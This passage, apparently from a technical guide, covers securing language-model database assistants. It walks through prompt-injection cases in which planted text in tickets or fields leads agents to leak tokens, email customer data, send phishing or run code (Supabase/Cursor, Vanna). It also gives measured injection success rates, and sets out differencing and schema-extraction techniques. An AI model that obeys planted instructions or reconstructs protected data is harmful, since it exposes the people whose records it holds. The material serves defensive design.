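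Some parsers accept statements they can't fully parse. SQLGlot, for example, can store an unsupported statement as a generic command with its text unparsed. A validator that looks only for forbidden nodes would find none in that command, but one that rejects every node type not on its allowlist would block it.

### Restricting a query to the user's own rows

A legitimate question can produce a query that returns too much data. For example, an employee asks for their own email address, and the model writes a query that returns everyone's. A validator could only reject that query, whereas query rewriting changes it so that it can reach only permitted data.

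Pedro and colleagues built this into LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain. LangShield intercepts the SQL after the model has written it. A configuration file names the sensitive tables and gives a condition for each, and the rewriter replaces every use of such a table with a smaller query containing that condition. If the user with ID 5 asks for an email address and the model requests all of them, the database receives:

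```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

The inner query selects one user's row, and the outer query can work only with that row. The user ID, 5 in this example, has to come from the application's login system. If a user claims to be somebody else, as on the job board, the model may write a query for user 2, but the database will search only user 5's row and find nothing.

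Row-level security does the same job inside the database and is the safer choice where it exists, because it doesn't depend on a program finding every use of a table. A rewriter misses a table that somebody forgot to list in the configuration, or one the query reaches through a view or a function. Databases also often merge a rewritten query's inner and outer levels and choose their own order of execution, although Pedro and colleagues write that the inner query runs first. If a condition in the outer query runs on a row the user can't see and causes an error, such as a division by zero, the error message reveals something about that row. PostgreSQL's row-level security guards against this by applying its own conditions first. Rewriting remains useful for databases without row-level security, such as MySQL.

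### How a correct rewrite can mislead

The idea is half a century old. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described it for INGRES, an early relational database built at Berkeley. Their example has a table of six employees:

| Name | Department | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith | toy | 10,000 |
| Jones | toy | 15,000 |
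| Adams | candy | 12,000 |
| Evans | candy | 14,000 |
| Baker | admin | 20,000 |
| Harding | admin | 40,000 |

Smith may see only Smith's own record. If Smith asks for the salary of Jones, INGRES adds the condition that the name must also be Smith. No row can satisfy both conditions, so the result is empty. In general, the system first finds the access rules that cover all the columns in the query. If *Q* is the query's own condition and *Q*₁ to *Qⱼ* are the conditions of those rules, the new condition is

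*Q* AND (*Q*₁ OR *Q*₂ OR … OR *Qⱼ*).

Stonebraker and Wong expected the extra conditions to add little time in most cases. But they noticed that rewriting queries causes the same problem with averages as row-level security. If Adams may see salaries only in the toy department and asks for the average salary in the company, the rewritten query returns the toy department's average of 12,500 instead of the true figure of 18,500. They write that this is "probably not what he wants".

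INGRES therefore let administrators choose whether the system would add the condition inside the average or allow unrestricted averages over a whole table. With the second option, a query for the average with no conditions returns 18,500. But if the query contains any condition, even one that every row satisfies, INGRES adds the restriction and returns 12,500. Stonebraker and Wong accepted that two logically identical queries could give different answers in exchange for this flexibility.

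That drawback is more serious when a language model writes the query. The model may or may not add a harmless condition, such as leaving out employees with no recorded salary, and the user doesn't see the difference. Under this rule, the same question could get different answers on different days.

Thirty years later, *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) called silent rewriting the Truman model, after the film whose hero lives on a television set and believes it is the real world. Under this model, a student who may see only their own grades asks for the highest grade in the course, gets their own, and concludes that they came top. The paper proposed a non-Truman model, in which the system either runs the query unchanged or refuses it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2007) summarise the two models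 as filtering and denying.

For a search box, the choice can depend on the query. If a salesperson asks for a list of orders and gets only those from their own region, the list is incomplete but each line is true. Totals, averages, rankings and answers such as "no customer has complained" can be false for the company as a whole. The application can detect most of these queries by the functions and sort orders in the syntax tree. It can then refuse them on restricted tables or attach a note that the answer covers only the salesperson's region. Code should add the note, because the model might leave it out of its summary.

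### What tests of checking and rewriting found

Pedro and colleagues tested LangShield against their seven attacks on the job board. Its filter permits only SELECT statements.

| Attack | Stopped by the filter | Stopped by the rewriter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a table | Yes | No |
| Change records | Yes | No |
| Copy out a whole table | No | Yes |
| Delete a table despite a ban on changes | Yes | No |
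| Read another user's data despite a ban | No | Yes |
| Falsify the answer given to another user | No | No |
| Change a record during another user's question | Yes | No |

Together the two stopped six of the seven. The falsified answer got through because it needs only a permitted query.

The filter added an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query and the rewriter added 1.87 milliseconds, using a parser written in Python on a desktop computer. A language model usually takes a second or more to write the query, so users would not notice either delay.

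These results are recorded as yes or no, without success rates. That matters less for a filter than for a model, because a filter that permits only SELECT will refuse a DROP command every time. But the attackers were trying to manipulate the language model rather than exploit gaps in the parser, and most later flaws in database servers have been parser gaps. Draxlr reports that Maximilian Hildebrand got around read-only mode in 14 servers, which failed in three recurring ways. Pedro and colleagues also didn't measure how many legitimate queries the filter and rewriter would block or distort.

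Miyamoto and colleagues compared a checker with a stricter technique, constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before it chooses one. Their system, PCC-SQL, follows the grammar of the unfinished query and, wherever a column name comes next, sets the scores of forbidden columns to minus infinity so the model can't choose them. For example, the model can write salary inside AVG but not in a list of columns to display. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on 1,034 questions from Spider, with column rules added.

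| Method | Forbidden queries | Permitted queries that ran | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the prompt | 30.7% | 50.1% | 525 |
| Rules in the prompt, checker, up to three retries | 0.4% | 50.2% | 740 |
| Constrained decoding | 0% | 88.7% | 521 |

The 0.4% is four queries, apparently cases where the model still broke the rules on its last attempt and the experiment counted that attempt as the output. An application would refuse them, bringing the figure to zero. The advantage of constrained decoding is therefore that it produces more permitted queries with fewer tokens.

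That advantage is smaller than it looks, because a permitted query that runs may answer a different question from the one the user asked. With the larger model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, constrained decoding gave the right result on 48.2% of the Spider questions that the rules allowed and 18.2% of those from BIRD. When the rules forbade the query that would naturally answer a question, Miyamoto and colleagues counted any permitted substitute as a success, whereas Fei and colleagues count such a substitution as a violation.

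PCC-SQL also needs access to the model's scores, so it doesn't work with models such as Claude that developers can reach only through a provider's service. It supports basic SQL but not features such as UNION or WITH. A separate checker works with any model, but Claude Opus 4.5 used about a third more tokens per question with a checker and retries. The application should limit retries, and its error messages should name only columns that the prompt already mentions, because naming others would help an attacker map the database.

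### Queries that take too long

A query can use only permitted data and still disable the database. This often happens by accident. Suppose the distributor has 5,000 customers and 200,000 orders, and the model forgets the condition that matches each order to its customer:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customer_list AS c
CROSS JOIN orders AS o
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
ORDER BY spent DESC
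LIMIT 5;
```

The database would handle 200,000 rows with the matching condition, but without it would pair every customer with every order, producing 5,000 × 200,000 = 1 billion pairs. At 10 million pairs per second, that would take 100 seconds. If the model also added 40,000 support tickets without a matching condition, the query would produce 40 trillion pairs and run for about 46 days. Even if the query finished, the answer would be worthless because every customer would have the same total.

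The LIMIT of five rows doesn't help because the database has to add up all the totals before it can find the five highest. Row limits still restrict how much data one query can copy out and how much text enters the next prompt. LangChain's template only instructs the model to limit its results unless the user asks for a specific number, so a user can ask for a million rows. A rewriter can enforce a maximum by adding a LIMIT to the outermost SELECT or lowering the one already there.

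A timeout limits the work itself:

```sql
ALTER ROLE sales_search SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

PostgreSQL now cancels any query from this account after five seconds. A session can change this setting, like the read-only default, so the validator must keep set_config() off its list of allowed functions. The application should also limit how many queries run at once, because a hundred four-second queries can overload a server without any of them reaching the timeout. A single agent that retries after every timeout can also overload the server.

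The application can often identify a resource-intensive query before running it. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command returns a query's planned steps, with estimates of the work and number of rows involved, without executing the query. For the faulty query above, the plan would include a step with about a billion rows, and the application could refuse any query with a step above, say, ten million. It must not use EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which runs the query. The estimates can be far off when the database's statistics are out of date, so the timeout is still necessary. A validator can also check the syntax tree and refuse any join that lacks a matching condition.

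Ready-made connectors differ in which of these limits they include. The open-source server mcp_ohmy_sql, according to its documentation, prevents expensive operations and limits result sets automatically. Bytebase, which sells a competing product, warns in *Top Open Source Multi-Database MCP Servers* that a prebuilt SQL tool in Google's database toolbox may have no read-only mode, row limit or timeout. A buyer should test for each limit with a deliberately slow query on a copy of the data.

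### Letting the model choose from prepared queries

The stricter alternative is to go back to parameterised queries, so that the model doesn't write SQL at all. For the manager's question, a programmer at the distributor would write this once:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customer_list AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.placed_on >= $1 AND o.placed_on < $2
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
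ORDER BY spent DESC
LIMIT LEAST($3, 50);
```

The model supplies only two dates and a number, so it can't add the staff table, omit the join condition or delete anything. If a user asks for a million customers, the last line reduces the number to 50.

Google's toolbox works this way when developers define their own tools in a configuration file. Bytebase considers this a real boundary because the agent runs the organisation's queries instead of its own. The toolbox also has authenticated parameters, whose values come from the user's login instead of the model, so a query for "my orders" can identify the employee in a way that no prompt can alter. But Bytebase notes that a prepared query that changes data runs without review as soon as the agent calls it. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can expose stored procedures, which are routines programmers wrote and saved in the database.

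With a governed set of measures, users can ask more questions while the model still writes no SQL. The distributor defines measures, such as revenue or number of orders, and properties by which users may group them, such as customer, city or month. The model chooses from these, and ordinary software builds the query. If there are six measures and eight properties, and a user may group by up to two properties at once, there are 6 × (1 + 8 + 28) = 222 combinations before any filters. Everyone also gets the same definition of revenue, so cancelled orders aren't included in one answer and left out of another.

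If a user needs only a little data, the application can avoid queries altogether. LangShield can load the user's own details into the prompt before the first question, and this stopped the same two attacks that the rewriter stopped. This would suit an employee asking about their own hours, but a long order history would make the prompt slow and expensive, or wouldn't fit.

Suppose the manager asks which customers bought in August but not since. If nobody has prepared a query for that comparison, a system limited to prepared queries can only fetch two lists and have the model compare them, which becomes unreliable when the lists are long. An agent could still investigate why Harrow Pumps ordered less by running one query for monthly totals and another for recent tickets, but it would miss any explanation that requires a combination nobody foresaw. The model can also choose the wrong query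 or misread "last quarter".

The distributor could offer prepared queries to most employees and free SQL to a few analysts, whose accounts have narrow rights and whose queries pass through the validator. If it records the questions that no prepared query could answer, its programmers will know which queries to add next. An auditor should check that the ordinary employees' assistant does not include the free-SQL tool, because a misled model can use it to bypass the prepared queries.

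## Handling the rows that come back

A query can comply with the database's rules and pass the validator, yet return a row that contains instructions. Pedro and colleagues planted such rows on their job board to falsify answers and take over an account.

### One ticket, from storage to the next action

Suppose the distributor gives its managers an agent that can do more than the sales search. It can read tickets, orders and customers' names, and it can send email so that managers can forward reports. Its database account is read-only, and a validator checks every query.

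On Monday a customer submits a ticket about a late delivery. Below the complaint, the customer adds a note to the assistant, made to look like a message from the IT department. It asks for a list of what every customer has spent, sent to an outside address. On Wednesday the manager asks what customers have complained about this week, and the agent writes:

```sql
SELECT opened_on, message
FROM tickets
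WHERE opened_on >= DATE '2026-11-30';
```

| What happens next | Why the protections allow it |
| --- | --- |
| The database returns 14 tickets, including the planted one | The query is a single SELECT on permitted columns |
| The framework adds the tickets to the prompt | The manager may read all of them |
| The model writes a query for each customer's total spending | Managers ask for these totals every day |
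| The model calls the email tool with the list | The validator checks only SQL |
| The model summarises the complaints | The manager sees the expected answer |

This theft needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) calls this combination a "lethal trifecta". If the agent could read only this customer's own records, there would be nothing to steal. If only employees could write tickets, the customer could not leave instructions. Without the email tool, the agent would have no obvious way to send the list outside the company. An agent that can change records can do harm even without an email tool, because an attacker can have it alter data or copy secrets to a place the attacker can read.

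Data can leak through features that are easy to overlook, such as chat windows that display images from the web, which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) mention in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A misled model can put stolen data in the address of an image link, and the manager's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The distributor's chat window should therefore not load outside images.

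### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 the research team General Analysis demonstrated the full combination on Supabase, a database hosting service. In its scenario, which Willison quotes, a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects through Supabase's MCP server with an administrative key that bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker to the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and posts the contents as a new message in the same ticket, where the attacker can read them.

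Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket. Willison wanted the documentation to warn about this kind of attack much more explicitly. Read-only mode blocks only one way of leaking data, and a coding agent may have other tools that can reach the web. Willison's *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (2025) describes an attack in which Zenity Labs used a support ticket to make Cursor's agent search the code for a secret and then contact an outside website.

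Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that it knew of no reported case of a customer losing data this way. It also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Row-level security does not protect a developer's data when the key in use bypasses its policies.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with models that flag dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers to connect agents to development databases or anonymised copies, never directly to production data. This is good advice for someone building an application, but a sales search has to read live data, so the distributor needs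 other defences.

### A hijacked summary and a chart that ran code

Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes an attack on the step that summarises query results. A customer service representative asks for a customer's purchase record, in which a field such as the delivery instructions contains planted text. The text causes the model to write an email instead of a summary. The email resembles an internal IT security notice and contains a legitimate-looking link to a malicious site. The service's automated email function sends it to colleagues. The attacker obtains no private data at this stage but has sent a phishing message from inside the company.

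Planted text can also spread through a cache. Park describes a system that stores earlier results with embeddings of their titles and reuses them for similar requests. An attacker who gets a poisoned entry into this cache can reach anyone who makes a similar request. Deleting the original row would not remove the cached copy.

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes a flaw in Vanna, an open-source text-to-SQL library that can also draw charts. After running a query, Vanna had a model write Python code for the chart, then ran that code. The model's prompt contained the user's question, the generated SQL and a description of the result's columns. JFrog's researchers asked for a query that returned only a fixed sentence, which told the model to put extra code at the start of its output. The sentence was part of the SQL, so it entered the chart prompt. Vanna ran the extra code, which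 listed files on the machine.

This flaw, CVE-2024-5565, let an attacker inject instructions directly through the question rather than through a poisoned row. But a SELECT-only validator would have approved the query, which read no tables. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) rates the severity 8.1 out of 10 and notes that charting was on by default. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to securing installations.

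A safer design lets the model choose the chart type and columns, then draws the chart with fixed code. If users need more flexible analysis, the generated code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or unnecessary network connections. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a sandbox kept every attack on the open-source agent DB-GPT from reaching the host machine. On each of the three other open-source agents tested, some attacks got outside the agent's permitted workspace. However, a sandbox does not protect the data inside it.

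### How often agents act on planted text

Wang and colleagues also ran DB-GPT with four different models and tested two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. They made 25 attempts with each technique, using five templates on five databases. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Agent | SQL planted in data | Program code planted in data | False facts in data fields | False rule in a document |
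| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% | 8% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% | 8% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 68% | 16% | 52% |
| Databricks | 0% | 0% | 24% | 80% |
| BigQuery | 24% | Not applicable | 8% | 84% |

An attack using planted SQL or code counts as successful if it has any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, so the success rates are not rates of data theft. An attack using false facts or rules counts as successful if the agent's answer comes within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure.

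GPT-5.2 had resisted every attack on TicketOracle, the concert assistant, but here planted SQL worked on it in 12 of 25 attempts. So a model's good record in one application is weak evidence that it will resist attacks in another. Databricks blocked all the planted SQL, and its responses often cited the policy it had to follow. If the attempts were independent, 25 failed attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

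Databricks did much worse with false rules in documents. In one of the researchers' examples, a planted file contains a rule to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The rule doesn't require the agent to break any policy and looks like ordinary business guidance, so an agent that is good at refusing suspicious commands can still apply it.

### Keeping the rows away from the model

The simplest defence is to show the results to the user without passing them back to the model. The application calls the model once to write the query, runs it and displays what the database returns. If a user asks for September's five biggest customers, a table with five rows is as useful as a sentence.

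Beurer-Kellner and colleagues extend this idea to an agent that writes both SQL and Python. The model writes the analysis code before seeing any results, and the code then processes the rows without a model reading them. Text in the database therefore cannot influence the model, although a malicious question still can. However, the agent can no longer judge whether the data answers the question, or adjust its next query. If developers restore that ability by giving the model the code's output, attackers can again influence it through text in the database. Error messages can also expose the model to this text, because PostgreSQL quotes any text it fails to convert to a number. When a query fails, the application should give the model only the error code.

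The distributor can keep some of the feedback by returning only numbers and dates to the model. An agent investigating Harrow Pumps could still compare monthly order totals and write another query, because outsiders can't hide instructions in a total. Customers' names are text that outsiders typed, so the model would see customer numbers instead, and ordinary code would put the names into the final answer. The tickets would go straight to the manager's screen without passing through the model.

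Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose having the database keep unchecked text out of the results. Each table gets a column that records whether a person or program has checked the row, and newly written rows start as unchecked. Query rewriting then removes any output row *o* that breaks this rule:

∀*v* ∈ *D*: (*v* ⇝ *o*) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(*v*).

In words, every value *v* in the database *D* that contributes to *o* must have passed the check. This rule is stricter than necessary. If the manager asks how many tickets arrived this week and one is unchecked, the count is withheld, even though a number can't contain instructions. The protection also depends on the quality of the check, which might be a simple search for suspicious patterns. Summers and colleagues call this early work, and their experiments measured speed, not resistance to attack.

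Pedro and colleagues recommend loading an employee's own hours and wage into the prompt to defend against direct attacks on private data. This sets a firm limit on data access only if the developer also removes the query tool. In LangShield, the model can still query the database if it judges the loaded facts insufficient. The loaded facts should also leave out free text written by other people, which could contain instructions.

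### Letting one model read and another act

A model that summarizes tickets for managers has to read them, but it does not need tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design with two models, which they credit to Willison. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a label, such as SUMMARY_1.

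For the question about complaints, the privileged model requests this week's tickets, has the quarantined model summarise them as SUMMARY_1, and has the application show SUMMARY_1 to the manager. The planted note can distort the summary, but the quarantined model can't query the orders table or send email. The application must not pass the summary back to the privileged model, because the summary could contain the planted text.

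A stricter version processes each ticket separately and limits the reply to a fixed list of categories, such as late delivery, damaged goods, wrong item or billing. Code rejects any other reply and counts the tickets in each category. The attacker can at worst get one of the 14 tickets put in the wrong category, which barely distorts the counts. The manager gets these counts but loses the detail in the complaints.

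The agent can also commit to its steps before reading any rows. If the manager asks for a summary of complaints to go to the head of sales, the plan is one query, one summary and one email to a fixed address. Planted text can't add a query or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email. A fixed plan works poorly for the investigation of Harrow Pumps, where each query depends on what earlier ones found. For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase recommends considering CaMeL, a published design that also separates untrusted data from the model in control.

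### Requiring approval

The application can also ask for the user's approval before the agent acts. If managers ask 80 questions a day and the agent runs five queries for each, approving every query means 400 decisions a day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval of every step impractical for a database agent, and Supabase expects users to tire of it. An attacker may also get a request approved because its dangerous part is off the edge of the screen, where the user doesn't see it.

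If the distributor requires approval only for sending email or changing records, managers might get six requests a day and have time to read each one. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should show them the exact recipient and full text, because a misled model could describe these falsely. The code should also remove invisible characters, which a model can use to hide data.

In the distributor's case, the manager had asked only for a summary of complaints, so a request to email every customer's spending to an unknown address would look wrong to anyone who read it. The user's approval is less useful as a safeguard when the user already expected an email and the planted text changes one sentence in it.

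### What LLM Guard's score means

A guard model can inspect the rows before the main model reads them. Pedro and colleagues built one, LLM Guard, into LangShield. LLM Guard has no access to the database and only checks whether the results appear to contain an attack. If they do, the application stops before passing them to the main model.

GPT-3.5 detected 55% of 60 attack prompts when it saw only the results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it had to write a short comment first. GPT-4 detected 98%, 95% and 93% under the same conditions, a drop of three prompts from first to last. The general-purpose detector Rebuff caught about 80% with either model.

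The researchers then expanded their collection to 1,120 malicious prompts, partly by having a language model write variations. With GPT-3.5, LLM Guard detected 99.55% of them, missing five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 2%. At that rate, if the distributor's managers ask 400 questions a day, eight harmless answers could be blocked daily. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results, and real tickets may be harder to judge, since a customer might innocently write "please ignore my previous message and send the parts to our other site".

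In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro and colleagues report an average of 0.43 seconds per check. According to the conference paper, the timing test used the 60 malicious prompts and took 64.15 seconds in total, or 1.07 seconds per prompt. Dividing the total by 150, the number of harmless results, gives the published 0.43 seconds.

The figure is also a poor guide to the delay for harmless questions. To save time, a small classifier checks the rows first, and the application skips the larger model if the classifier finds an attack. Harmless rows go through both. Without the classifier, the test took 147.3 seconds, or between 1 and 2.5 seconds per check, depending on which sample size is right. A manager asking an ordinary question on the same equipment should expect a delay in that range.

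The bigger problem is that the test set was fixed. The analysts wrote the prompts to fool the assistants, not the guard, and many of the 1,120 were variations on the same ideas. The score shows that LLM Guard detects attacks similar to ones its developers already had. An attacker who adapts will look for wordings like the five that got through, and needs only one that works. The customer in our example can't see whether a ticket gets past the guard, but can practise elsewhere because LangShield's code is public. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks could get around the guard. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks adapted to each defence get past existing protections against prompt injection.

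### Detecting attacks or removing an ingredient

Pedro and colleagues accept that no single measure will stop every attack and recommend several layers of defence, including a guard. Their goal is "not perfection, but containment". On this view, an organisation can keep an agent that both reads text and acts on it, as long as successful attacks become rare and their effects are limited.

Willison, like Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, wants designs in which a successful injection can't cause serious harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

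For theft and unauthorised changes, removing an ingredient of the attack is better than relying on a guard to catch it. Suppose planted text works on an agent 48% of the time and a guard catches nine attacks in ten. A single ticket then succeeds about 5% of the time, but tickets are free to submit, and if attempts were independent, 20 of them would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Pedro and colleagues' results also support removal. Their filter stopped the account takeover by refusing every query that would change data, so the guard didn't need to recognise the planted text.

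Detecting planted text is easier to justify as a defense against falsified answers, because there is no email tool or write permission to remove. A model that summarizes tickets for a manager has to read them, including any text an attacker has planted. A guard can catch some of that text, and showing the original tickets beside the summary lets the manager notice what the guard missed.

The distributor could therefore split the managers' agent in two. One agent would work with orders, see only numbers and dates, and send reports only to addresses in the staff directory. A separate model without tools would summarise tickets after a guard had checked them. A manager who wants to know why Harrow Pumps ordered less would use both and connect the results.

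## Limiting what permitted answers reveal

Even when a database enforces every permission correctly, people can work out forbidden values from permitted ones. Suppose the distributor hides the salary column but lets site supervisors read hourly wages and hours worked. A supervisor who sees that an employee called Moss earns $25 an hour and worked 1,780 hours in the year can multiply the two to get Moss's salary of $44,500.

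A column grant or a validator allows this because the query never names the forbidden column. Fei and colleagues use the same pair of columns as an example of what their role benchmark leaves out, so a low violation rate on that benchmark is not evidence that a system prevents this. Software that tracks where data came from can also miss the problem. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a system that records the source columns of each derived value but does not catch sensitive information when the derivation never names the sensitive column. The paper calls this its most important gap for production use.

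The administrator can look for such combinations before granting access by having a programmer check, on a copy of the data, how closely the permitted columns predict each hidden one. Here, wage times hours matches the salary in every row, so the distributor should withhold the wage from supervisors who plan shifts, since they need only the hours. But if job title and length of service predict pay to within 5%, somebody has to decide whether that is too close, because hiding both would make the staff table nearly useless.

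### Subtracting one average from another

Now suppose managers may ask for average salaries but never individual ones. Ten people work at the dock, and their average is $40,000. A manager asks again, leaving out Moss, and the other nine average $39,500. Multiplying each average by the number of people gives two totals, and the difference is Moss's salary:

10 × 40,000 − 9 × 39,500 = 400,000 − 355,500 = 44,500.

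This is a differencing attack. Both queries obey the rule, so a system that checks queries one at a time would allow both. The constrained decoding that Miyamoto and colleagues tested can ensure that salaries appear only in averages, but it guarantees this only for each query on its own. It also controls how a query uses a column but not how many people the query covers, so it would permit the average salary of everyone named Moss.

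Rounding offers little protection in small groups. If the search box rounded both averages to the nearest $100, the result would be off by at most $950 (10 × 50 + 9 × 50).

### What a chat interface adds

Differencing was a known hazard of databases long before language models, but natural-language search makes it easier. A fixed report on dock salaries gives the manager no way to leave Moss out, and doing so in SQL takes some skill. In a search box, the manager only has to type "and without Moss?", which someone might ask innocently to see whether one person distorts the average. An agent can also plan the queries and do the subtraction itself.

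Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would rebuild protected records from permitted queries. In one technique, the attacker spelled out each query. In the other, the attacker stated only the goal and left the planning to the agent. Each figure is the share of 25 attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Attacker plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
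| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |

So agents do this on request, though not reliably. Letting the agent plan saved the attacker effort, but on DB-GPT all four models succeeded less often when given only a goal. Some of the successes may not be pure inference, because Wang and colleagues list a database connection with excess rights among the weaknesses that both techniques exploit. The experiment always included someone who wanted the protected data, so it did not measure how often an agent discloses a salary while answering an innocent question.

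### Learning which tables exist

To combine wages with hours, an attacker first has to know that both columns exist. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, showed how to find out from a system that displays the SQL it writes but keeps the list of tables hidden. Their attack has four steps:

1. Send the system 50 inputs, some of them random characters and others questions about the database's structure.
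2. Have GPT-4 read the replies and guess the tables, columns and data types, including related tables that have not appeared yet.
3. Have GPT-4 write 30 more questions to fill the gaps, and send those too.
4. Have GPT-4 assemble the final structure from all the replies.

At the distributor, a question about which customers complain most would produce SQL that joins customers to tickets. That one reply reveals both tables and the column that links them.

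Klisura and Rios scored the reconstructions with F1, where 1 means the attack found every name and invented none. They also tried a protective prompt that told the model to answer "N/A" to gibberish, questions that did not fit the database, and any request about its structure.

| Attacked model | Tables, Spider | Columns, Spider | Tables, BIRD | Columns, BIRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned for SQL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
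| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, protective prompt | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, protective prompt | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The protective prompt worked well against crude attempts on GPT-4. On Spider, it cut the table score for a single blunt request from 0.47 to 0.04, and for random characters alone from 0.65 to 0.01. It did much less against the full attack, because a reply to a sensible question has to name real tables. The low column scores on BIRD are partly due to the small number of initial inputs. With 300 instead of 50, the score for GPT-4 rose from 0.35 to 0.60. But the test databases averaged only five to seven tables, and a company database with hundreds would take longer to map.

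Klisura and Rios argue that knowing a database's structure helps an attacker write precise injections, but they did not measure how much. The benefit is probably modest where the system is otherwise easy to question. The attackers on Pedro and colleagues' job board started without table names and got them by asking, and models can often guess a name like "salary". Knowing a column's name also doesn't give an attacker permission to read it. Knowing the structure is more useful for inference, because it shows which permitted columns to combine. Some names are also secrets in themselves, such as a table called site_closures.

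Klisura and Rios recommend including in the prompt only the tables that the user may access. The distributor can then keep displaying the SQL, because the model has no hidden names to repeat. However, the model may refuse less reliably, as GPT-5-mini did.

### Group sizes and overlapping groups

The simplest defence against differencing is a minimum group size. If the system refuses any average over fewer than five people, nobody can get the average salary of employees named Moss. The system should count distinct people rather than rows, because a join can repeat one employee five times. But a minimum size alone does not stop the subtraction, because the groups of ten and nine both pass.

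The system can also compare each new group with earlier ones and refuse if they differ by fewer than five people. This blocks the question without Moss. It requires storing who was in each group, since different wordings can select the same people, and it also blocks harmless questions, such as how one retirement changed the average. Three answers can still get around it. Suppose the company has five people at a north site, five at a south site, and Moss alone in an office:

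| Group | People | Average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 11 | $40,500 | $445,500 |
| North site | 5 | $39,000 | $195,000 |
| South site | 5 | $41,200 | $206,000 |
| Left over: Moss | 1 | | $44,500 |

Every pair of groups differs by at least six people, so the comparison finds nothing wrong.

Refusals can leak information too. If the system refuses to average the salaries of dock staff who earn more than $60,000, the manager learns that fewer than five of them do. The averages-only label in Miyamoto and colleagues' system prevents this leak because it forbids using the salary in a condition.

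For a small company, fixed groups are more practical than judging every question. The administrator defines them in a view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW site_pay AS
  SELECT site, AVG(salary) AS average_salary
  FROM staff
  GROUP BY site
  HAVING COUNT(salary) >= 5;
```

Managers can query this view but not the salaries behind it, so they cannot leave out a named person. The administrator should not also publish a company-wide average, because managers could then do what the table above shows. Merging the office with another site would prevent this.

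Staff changes are the remaining weakness. If Moss joined the dock team in October, the September average of $39,500 and the October average of $40,000 reveal the same salary as before. The distributor could store the averages and update each one only after at least five people have joined or left. Managers would then be unable to ask about groups nobody planned for, such as drivers in their first two years.

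### Query budgets and random noise

A query budget limits how many questions about sensitive data each person may ask. Differencing can expose a salary with only two answers, so a budget mainly limits how much data is exposed. With 20 questions, a manager could ask for the average salary of a large team and then for 19 averages that each leave out a different person, which reveals 19 salaries.

Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer depends very little on any one person. Let *M* be the procedure that produces answers, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

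Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Changing Moss's salary can make an answer at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, but up to 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. If all salaries lie between $20,000 and $120,000, one person in a group of ten can change the average by at most 100,000 / 10 = $10,000. The cost therefore depends heavily on the size of the group:

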